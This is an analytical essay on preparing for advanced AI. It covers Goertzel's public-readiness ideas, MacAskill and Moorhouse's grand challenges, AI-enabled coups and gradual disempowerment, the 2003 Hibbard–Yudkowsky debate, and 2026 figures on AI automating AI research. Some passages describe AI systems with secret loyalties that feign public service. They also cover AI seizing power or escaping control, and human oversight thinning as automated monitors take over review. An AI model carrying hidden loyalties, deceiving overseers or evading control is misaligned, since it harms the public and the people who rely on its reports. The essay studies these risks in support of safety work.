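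In a chapter of the essay collection *Intelligence Unbound*, Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued for open-source AI development, so that people could decide democratically which values the systems should have. This would give more people a say, but it would also let anybody change a system's values after its release. A majority could agree on good values for the main version and still have no control over modified copies.

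Goertzel's 2004 education programme has a different weakness. He wanted to make as many people as possible "comfortable with the ideas involved", so that their educated judgments could count. But if the risk were too great, a well-informed public would be right to feel uncomfortable. Someone evaluating such a programme should therefore test whether people have become better at finding errors in a company's argument that its model is safe, which a rise in public approval wouldn't show.

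It may be easier to influence the people who build AI, because there are far fewer of them. On the podcast, Goertzel wished that more of them were in compassionate states of mind instead of trying to make one company richer or one country more powerful. Kurzweil cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as an example of professional restraint. Scientists there assessed the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. He credits the resulting guidelines with 39 years free of significant problems. The conference shows that researchers can agree on limits for their own work, though the record may have been clean because the danger was small all along. In a competitive industry, if a scrupulous researcher resigns, the company can hire someone less scrupulous.

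### How people react to upheaval

People with no influence over AI systems would still have to live with the effects on their jobs, politics and daily lives. Frightened people may look for someone to blame, follow a leader who promises to end the confusion, or demand that their country race ahead of its enemies. Calmer and better-informed people would plausibly do less of this.

How much personal readiness matters depends on the speed of the change. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine needs little more than a week, so people's composure makes no difference. If the change instead brings ten years of unemployment and political strain, how people treat one another during those years could decide whether their institutions survive. Personal readiness therefore matters most in a soft takeoff, which also gives people more time to develop it.

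There is little evidence that anyone can produce this readiness on purpose. Ingram mentioned research on how meditation affects craving and the stress hormone cortisol, and brain scans of people in deep concentration. These studies are about individuals, and people who sleep better and worry less may still support an arms race. Goertzel was working with Jeffrey Martin, who runs a 45-day course in "awakening", to extend the course with language models. Ingram had heard second-hand that courses like this might subtly encourage participants to claim more than they could sustain. Goertzel defended Martin's efforts to collect data but acknowledged that the data come from participants who choose to keep reporting.

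A fast mass programme could also do harm. Ingram says intensive practice can terrify or disorient people, or leave them disgusted with their partners and wanting to abandon their ordinary lives. He thinks teachers should warn people about this in advance, which would be difficult if millions were learning from software.

Calm can also be the wrong response. If AI systems were about to escape human control, people would need to be alarmed enough to stop them, and a population that had learned to accept whatever comes might react too late. An accurate understanding of the danger and the ability to act on it would help most, and people can have both without feeling calm.

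### Good intentions and bad goals

The main objection to this argument is that good people can still build a machine with bad goals. In 2000, the founders of Yudkowsky's institute wrongly assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral, and their good intentions would not have made up for that mistake.

In 2004, Goertzel proposed raising an AI system somewhat like a child, teaching it by example and scolding it when it behaved badly, while also inspecting and modifying its "brain". He wanted to teach it to value joy, growth and choice, and also to build those values into its architecture. But he admitted that nobody knew how to make a system keep its basic goals while it repeatedly rewrote itself.

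Goertzel guessed that abstract principles would survive an AI's rewriting of itself better than specific rules, such as a rule against killing humans, and he hoped to test this on simple self-modifying systems. Even if he is right, a principle that survives can still have terrible consequences. He notes that the principles of joy and growth, without the principle of choice, would permit a machine to painlessly annihilate unhappy minds and replace them with better ones. Whoever chooses the principles has to foresee such consequences, which takes careful analysis as well as kindness.

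Builders' values still affect which problems they try to solve. Goertzel told Ingram that designers could make an AI system compassionate from the start, without it needing to meditate. But he said most of the field thinks only about serving business, military or espionage goals. Compassionate builders might attempt the design he has in mind, though they would still have to make it work, and they might wait longer before releasing something they didn't understand.

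### Which claims are too vague to test

Goertzel and Montes want humanity to raise its level of consciousness, but there is no agreed scale for measuring that, and they don't say what level would be enough. There will also be at most one singularity to observe, and whether it goes well or badly, a believer can say that people's readiness decided the outcome.

People disagree about which values would count as readiness. In 2004, Goertzel thought belief in God was, on the whole, ethically undesirable, and he felt responsible for keeping it out of AI systems, although he knew most people consider it good. He also hoped that a broad group of people would choose the principles for those systems, but such a group might well choose the belief he wanted to keep out.

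They also disagree about what a good outcome is. Goertzel cared greatly about humanity, but he thought leaving the universe a legacy of joy, growth and freedom mattered much more than the human race lasting for millions of years. Many people would call a future without humans a catastrophe, whatever replaced them, so people who agreed on what had happened could still disagree about whether preparation had worked.

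Narrower versions of the claim are easier to test. An AI company could offer Goertzel's kind of training to a random half of its teams and see whether they reported more faults in their models or delayed more releases for safety reasons than the other half. A government could run a similar trial in towns expected to lose many jobs to automation, and compare crime, political violence and support for neighbours in the years that follow.

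## The argument that aligned AI would still leave decisive choices open

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people have a great deal to prepare for even if AI is aligned. They oppose a view they find common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and if it succeeds, aligned AI can solve all our other problems.

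MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that failing to align AI would be a disaster. But they think some problems will arise before any AI that could solve them exists, and that people can solve others only while nobody knows who will control such an AI.

### A century of progress in ten years

The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year. Once AI systems can do almost all the thinking in research, which they expect within two decades, total research effort would grow much faster than it ever has.

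More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because people make the easy discoveries first and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calculates that a century of progress in ten years would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort. It rounds this up to 1,000-fold, then multiplies by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, giving 10,000-fold. In its conservative scenario, companies can no longer scale up training runs and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

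That is a thousand times more than they need, so their conclusion could hold even if the growth rates are far off. The calculation is less informative about what that century of progress would contain. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than drug development or high-energy physics, and they note that the average could reach a century's worth of progress even if the slow fields made none. But the dangers depend on which fields advance. A century of progress in pure mathematics might not give anyone a new weapon, whereas computational biology, which they also expect to speed up, could help someone design a pathogen.

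### Decisions at the old speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse show what such a decade might be like by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

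If everything sped up equally, including people, history would turn out the same, only faster. Problems arise when some things keep their old pace. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of these meetings.

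The missile crisis is a vivid illustration but a poor guide to how faster science would affect crises. It lasted as long as it did partly because ships take days to cross an ocean and leaders chose to deliberate, and faster science changes neither. Faster invention would more plausibly bring more crises per decade, with less time to learn from each before the next.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of the resulting problems grand challenges. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines these as developments where decisions about how to handle them change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. On this scale, immediate, painless human extinction is zero, and a civilization in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome is 100 percent. If the future would be worth half of the best possible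 one provided humanity survives, a decision that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points would just reach the threshold.

The concept of a grand challenge is broader than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. If a totalitarian regime permanently seized 1 percent of all resources, most of that potential would remain, but a technology that made the seizure possible could still be a grand challenge. The risk of a world dictatorship that people had only a tiny chance of overthrowing could also be one. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can still use the concept.

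In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list challenges that include loss of control, new weapons, seizures of power, technologies that let a regime fix its values forever, the legal status of AI systems that may be conscious, claims to resources in space, mass persuasion, and competition that rewards recklessness. On weapons, they calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Some of the challenges are opportunities, such as sharing enormous new wealth. They expect to have missed many, since people in 1925 couldn't have foreseen most of what the next century would bring.

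The threshold for a grand challenge is low, and nobody can measure a thousandth of the value of the future, so deciding what goes on the list takes judgement. The list is also unranked, so a challenge that decides half the value of the future appears alongside one that decides a thousandth. Someone could therefore accept the whole list and still think that alignment matters more than everything else on it.

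### The preparations they propose

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a wide range of work that people could begin now:

- Spread power by keeping data centres and chip suppliers in several democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI.
- Help responsible people into positions of power. Voters, investors and journalists can all do this, and machine-learning researchers could refuse as a bloc to work for reckless employers, at least until AI can do their jobs.
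- Build AI tools that check arguments, make forecasts and advise on policy, and make sure that civil servants can use them. In early 2025, American and British officials in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful public models.
- Decide in advance how AI systems should behave in rare, high-stakes situations, for example when a president's order may conflict with the constitution.
- Start designing laws for digital minds and for property in space. Some of the space rules could take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.
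- Agree on an event that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that people don't overlook a series of small advances.
- Slow down the fastest phase, either by requiring safety tests before release or by letting one country keep a comfortable lead in return for sharing the benefits.

They also suggest starting the explosion earlier. If researchers find more of the possible improvements to algorithms now, fewer will remain for AI systems to find in a rush, and progress at the peak may be slower. This is hard to reconcile with the advice of Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wanted safety research to outpace capability research. Faster progress today would certainly bring dangerous machines closer, but it might not slow the peak.

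MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this work has little downside if an intelligence explosion never comes. That is true of drafting a space law or training civil servants, but less true of slowing down a technology that could cure diseases.

### Which problems could wait

Many of the challenges will arise only after superintelligence exists, so one could object that alignment is the only thing worth working on in advance. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, making preparations such as a space treaty useless. If it were aligned, people could ask it for help, and it would do the job far better than we could today.

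MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems and reject it for others:

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Largely | AI may soon make today's manual searches redundant |
| Nanotechnology, and technology that reshapes people's preferences | Largely | Both will probably arrive late, though a few people should study them now |
| Attempts by people to seize power with AI | No | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the winners would then control the superintelligence |
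| AI that damages public reasoning | No | It may arrive before AI that can help to govern it |
| Rules on autonomous weapons and on space | No | States are setting precedents now, and the last major space agreement has lasted almost 60 years |
| Choosing responsible leaders | No | Terms of office last for years |
| A bargain between rivals to share power | No | The winner would no longer have a reason to share |

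People can also deliberately postpone a problem. States could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that a superintelligence could later help them decide how to govern space.

The bargain to share power is the clearest example of something a superintelligence couldn't supply afterwards. The United States and China might agree that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them.

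That preference makes sense only if each further gain is worth less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of the world is worth half as much as the whole. A country that puts its chance of winning at *p* would then accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*². If both countries put their chances at 50 percent, each would settle for just over 25 percent, which leaves plenty to bargain over. If both are overconfident and put their chances at 80 percent, each demands at least 64 percent and they can't agree. So a deal requires the rivals to be fairly realistic about their chances, as well as uncertain about who will win.

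The loser would then need some way to hold the winner to the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult, but they think AI might help. For example, two countries could verifiably restrict their automated armies to actions the treaty allows. This political agreement would be only as reliable as the engineers' ability to build those restrictions and prove that they work.

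An aligned superintelligence would also help only people who could use it and were willing to listen. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. They might prefer an AI system that flatters them, or forbid their staff to use the aligned one. Perhaps only the heads of a few companies would have access. Early decisions about the character of AI systems and who may use them would influence all the advice those systems later give.

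How well these answers rebut the objection depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a hard takeoff, fewer problems would arise before superintelligence. But people would also have no time to negotiate a treaty or replace a leader, so the work they had finished beforehand would matter more.

### When obedient machines help a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a few people, or even one, could seize a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

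If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, plotters trying to seize power no longer need people who might refuse to obey. Better alignment can then make their plot more likely to succeed, because an army of machines is more useful to them if it reliably follows orders.

Plotters could also build AI systems with secret loyalties. These systems would appear to serve the public while advancing one group's interests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the coup report's comparison of such a system to a human spy. Unlike a spy, who is one person, a few compromised systems could give rise to a whole AI workforce.

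A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about companies' internal use of AI, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without oversight, they could begin using it to gather power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger will arrive before a takeover by AI alone, since AI could surely seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some. It's plausible that this kind of takeover will become possible first, though that doesn't show that anyone will try it. The two dangers are also connected, because a plotter who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI to hand over the power, and has fewer people left to stop it if it doesn't.

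Some of the remedies are technical. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to consider training AI systems to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, including legal ones. Developers would have to decide how confident a system must be that an order is unconstitutional before refusing it. A system that refuses too readily might disobey a legitimate government in an emergency, but one that is too slow to refuse might give in to a clever legal argument.

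Such training does not protect against developers who are part of the plot. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A plotter who corrupted one provider's systems would then still have to deal with the others.

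These checks can conflict with efforts to prevent loss of control. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention proposals to merge the development of advanced AI into a single project, so that developers feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. But such a project would also be an ideal place from which to seize power.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if nobody plotted and AI systems obeyed. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

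In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, people will have less to spend, and businesses will have less reason to make what they want. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits will depend less on its citizens, and one with automated police and soldiers will need less of their consent. Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, beliefs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when the community failed, but AI systems could keep spreading them afterwards.

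This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rival states.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. People would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil and other natural resources, whose rulers can afford to be less responsive because they need less tax from their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government stops depending on its citizens, especially if people build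 them beforehand. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and its army.

In the milder version of the scenario, people stay rich while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. They might be better off every year and still lose the ability to choose where society is going. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough protection. England's landowners were rich at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs, as Kulveit and colleagues note, citing an essay by Beren Millidge.

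An aligned assistant could warn its user about all of this, but the user might still have good reason to automate, since one company's restraint would change very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI diplomats could broker agreements that people can't reach by themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests. Such delegates could help only if the people they represented still had something to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think competition will favour honest and reliable AI, because users prefer it, while Kulveit and colleagues think competition will favour replacing people. Both could be right, because an honest and reliable system can still take its user's job.

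Developers have fewer technical remedies here than against coups. They can train a system to refuse an order to arrest a parliament, but they can't sensibly train it to refuse a million ordinary requests to automate tasks. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, such as by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

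### Work on gradual disempowerment in 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to make the idea of gradual disempowerment more precise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline too subtly for people to notice until they have already given up their authority. It finds that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

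*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. It counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of getting it back. The paper adds that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment, since people depend completely on electricity companies but can still regulate them. This suggests that watching whether people can still reverse a decision to use AI is more useful than counting the tasks AI performs. However, the scale doesn't show who has the influence, so a society in which a few people make all the decisions might still score high.

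The change might first be visible in ordinary work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects people's values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while they still do part of it. Researchers could look for this drift now by comparing what the teams produce with what people produce alone.

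*Gradual Disempowerment* also has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside a slow loss of human influence. That combination is questionable because people who noticed they were losing influence would have every reason to interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues address this kind of doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion. This political prediction may well come true, but it becomes less likely as more people understand the danger early.

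Researchers also disagree about whether to call this loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the two ideas as similar and cites three mechanisms that Bales described in 2024: AI systems might dominate people, take away their power to obtain what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The last could happen without any hostile act, and people might then not discover that they had lost control until they first tried to change course.

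### Whether keeping control has to come first

People who prioritize alignment can reply that losing control to a misaligned superintelligence rules out every other choice, so that a treaty on space resources or a well-run civil service would then be worth nothing. This is a strong reason to keep working on alignment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think that AI takeover gets much less attention than it should.

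The permanence of a takeover by misaligned AI would justify working on alignment alone only if people could correct every other failure later, and some of those failures may be just as permanent. A dictator's human supporters can lose faith, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could store the values of its AI supporters and copy them unchanged, much as people have preserved scriptures and constitutions for centuries. A human dictatorship might still preserve more of what people care about than a machine with alien goals would, and a later ruler might reform it. That could justify giving alignment more weight than other work, but not working on it exclusively.

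A coup or an arms race could come before any superintelligence, and whoever won would decide how carefully to build one. A political failure could therefore prevent researchers from finishing the technical work.

Some choices also affect both kinds of danger, so it is risky to address one danger before thinking about the other. If AI systems had legal rights, such as the right to own property, they could pursue their goals openly and might have less reason to deceive people or seize power. But these rights would also give them legitimate power, which could speed up gradual disempowerment. The rights could also prevent developers from using some methods for aligning and controlling AI.

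## The 2003 dispute and its assumptions, checked against 2026

People were arguing about whether to work on the technical design of AI or on politics long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In May 2003, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on two public mailing lists. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had written *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Yudkowsky replied for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now MIRI. They disagreed largely because they expected AI to develop in different ways, and we can now check some of those expectations.

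### The exchange of May 2003

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) had published guidelines for building a Friendly AI. It expected any regulations Congress adopted to be unworkable, and it thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make their machines safe. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) answered that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

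Hibbard expected the important ideas to come from individual researchers, many of whom would want to benefit everyone. But wealthy organizations would read those ideas in published papers or buy them, and governments might seize them. The most powerful AI systems would then run on an organization's five-billion-dollar computer, not on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar one. Companies would build their systems to pursue profit, and governments would build theirs to pursue political and military power. He concluded that only a strong public movement could protect everyone else, by making governments regulate the values of AI systems and set up an agency to monitor developers.

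Yudkowsky replied the next day that "there is nothing to fight over". In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) argued that builders should give a machine the human ability to recognize moral mistakes and improve, using a method that represents the whole species, rather than fix their own morality in it forever. Rival groups would then have no built-in morality to fight over. Builders who wanted a machine to serve only themselves would fail, because they wouldn't understand minds well enough to make it do what they meant. He thought the real danger was that somebody with enormous computing power might produce an AI without understanding it and destroy the world by accident.

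For the same reason, he saw little use in regulation. He couldn't write rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to write the rules themselves.

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected all of them. Hibbard (2003), under the same title, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered each one:

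| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AI systems are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", since intelligence includes understanding long-term effects |
| A system's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory and kind of AI | Power depends on algorithms as well as computers, but powerful organizations will get the essential algorithms because nobody can keep them secret for long |
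| There is no rapid self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and everyone's AI improves at about the same rate | He didn't know where Yudkowsky had got this, as his book discussed how AI would evolve |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because giving it a morality is easy | He had never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People already expect officials to regulate nuclear energy, and AI will be unsafe if nobody regulates it |
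| Officials can identify design choices on which society and the builders have conflicting interests, and settling these conflicts is worth more than the builders' greater competence | AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and AI built for military victory may kill many people |

On 23 May, Ben Goertzel suggested that the two sides differed mainly over speed. The institute worried about a hard takeoff, in which one system improves itself after a radical insight. Hibbard's safeguards, such as regulation and peer review, could work in a soft takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this, writing that programs with large social effects but no capacity for rapid self-improvement weren't the kind of AI he worried about, and that he might regard disputes over them as ordinary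 politics.

Three days later, again under the title *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) agreed that timing was important. He expected the first truly intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to follow years or even decades later. He thought a machine couldn't reason intelligently about horses until it had connected the word to how horses look, sound, smell and feel. He considered regulation counterproductive for the time being, but expected a public that had grown up with science fiction to demand it once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence.

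Hibbard also answered the objection that regulation would slow law-abiding projects and let outlaws finish first. He argued that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, while a government could fund a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought a complete ban was impossible, and he put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

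### Enforcing a safe design

Hibbard returned to the question of enforcement after Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005), he pointed out that a plan that ignores politics works only if SIAI builds AI before anybody else. He found this hard to imagine because SIAI's competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense.

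Even if the institute won, Hibbard expected the government to take over its project. In 1977, the computer scientist George Davida tried to patent an encryption device, and according to Hibbard the government threatened him with prison if he continued or publicized the work. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine would decline to create superintelligent minds if it found that people's wishes didn't agree closely enough. Hibbard noticed that this wouldn't stop another group from creating them by a different method.

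Hibbard (2006) asked in May of that year, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? MIRI now concedes much of his point by campaigning for an international halt, which depends on governments. But it is also asking them for something close to the prohibition that Hibbard considered impossible.

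By 2012, Hibbard thought the political problems of AI safety were harder than the technical ones. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to learn what people value. So he was more afraid of a machine that understood its rich owners perfectly and dominated everyone else for them than of one that misunderstood people.

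Muehlhauser wasn't sure which problems were harder. He replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A superintelligent machine could learn what people want and still have no reason to act on it. He compared getting the first such machine to act on what people want with making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

Hibbard answered that reasonable people rate human extinction as about the worst possible outcome, so any fair combination of their values should rule it out. But this assumes that the builders have made the machine act on those values, which Muehlhauser doubted they could do. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof and that he and Muehlhauser had different intuitions. His other argument, which doesn't depend on intuition, is that slowing down AI development worldwide would take intense political effort, and so would making every developer use a safe design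 once one was found.

### Who owns the largest systems

Hibbard was right that wealthy organizations would own the most powerful AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The paper's 22 authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

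They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in research runs of up to eight hours. If future systems matched human experts and needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is hundreds of times as many researchers as any AI company employs.

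A commenter on the 2012 dialogue expected fairness to prevail, because people would rather fund and support an AI project that served everyone than one that served an exclusive club. Another commenter suggested testing the argument by replacing "AI project" with "company". Investors have since funded AI companies on an enormous scale, so the second commenter was closer to right. Hibbard was less accurate about which organizations would lead, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed when he listed the institute's competitors.

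Yudkowsky was right that AI progress depends on more than computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that developers have increased the computing power used for training four- to fivefold each year since 2010, while better methods make the same computing power three to ten times as effective each year. If those rates are roughly right, better methods account for between two fifths and three fifths of the combined growth.

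Yet better methods may also favour the organizations with the largest computers. In one of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, new methods improved efficiency about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Finding new methods takes computing power too. In 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. So even if everyone can read about an idea, as Hibbard expected, the richest developers can do the most with it.

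Yudkowsky also feared that large computers might let people build AI they didn't understand. That fairly describes today's developers, who can train very capable systems but don't know how to make them reliably pursue the goals the developers intend.

### How much AI research AI systems do

Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. A paper from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, puts the figure above 90 percent by November (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). Claude also "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from about 1 percent early in 2026, meaning it completes that work with only high-level human supervision.

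OpenAI's researchers use 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. On his blog, Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These are the companies' own figures, and they mostly measure how much work AI does, not how much progress results. Writing more code doesn't necessarily improve the research. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has looked at progress more directly. It found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI systems contributing to the increase.

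AI models were less impressive in another METR test, based on the NanoGPT speedrun. In the speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test was hard for anyone, though, because the easy improvements had already been made.

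People still set the direction of research and make the important decisions about training and releasing models, but they now slow the work down. Anthropic found that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so a session could be up to five times as fast without the waiting. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand the remaining decisions to AI.

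Companies have already handed most of the checking of AI activity over to automated systems. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that people might be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can fully build their own successors.

### Whether the improvement sustains itself

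Goertzel thought the dispute depended on how fast AI would progress, which we can't tell just from how much research AI does. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, so progress speeds up only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Cunningham and colleagues divide this feedback into three steps. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. They estimate how strongly each step responds to the one before and multiply the three numbers. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

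They measure capability with an index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, they put the response of algorithms to research effort at about 1. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the product to pass 1, each extra point therefore has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

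They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high. By this calculation, the improvement does not yet sustain itself.

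But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would average about 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. In a METR note (2026), two of them describe the estimate as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen once AI did all the research. In their model, *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If better software brings proportionally more AI researchers, the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

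Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues use the averages, a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

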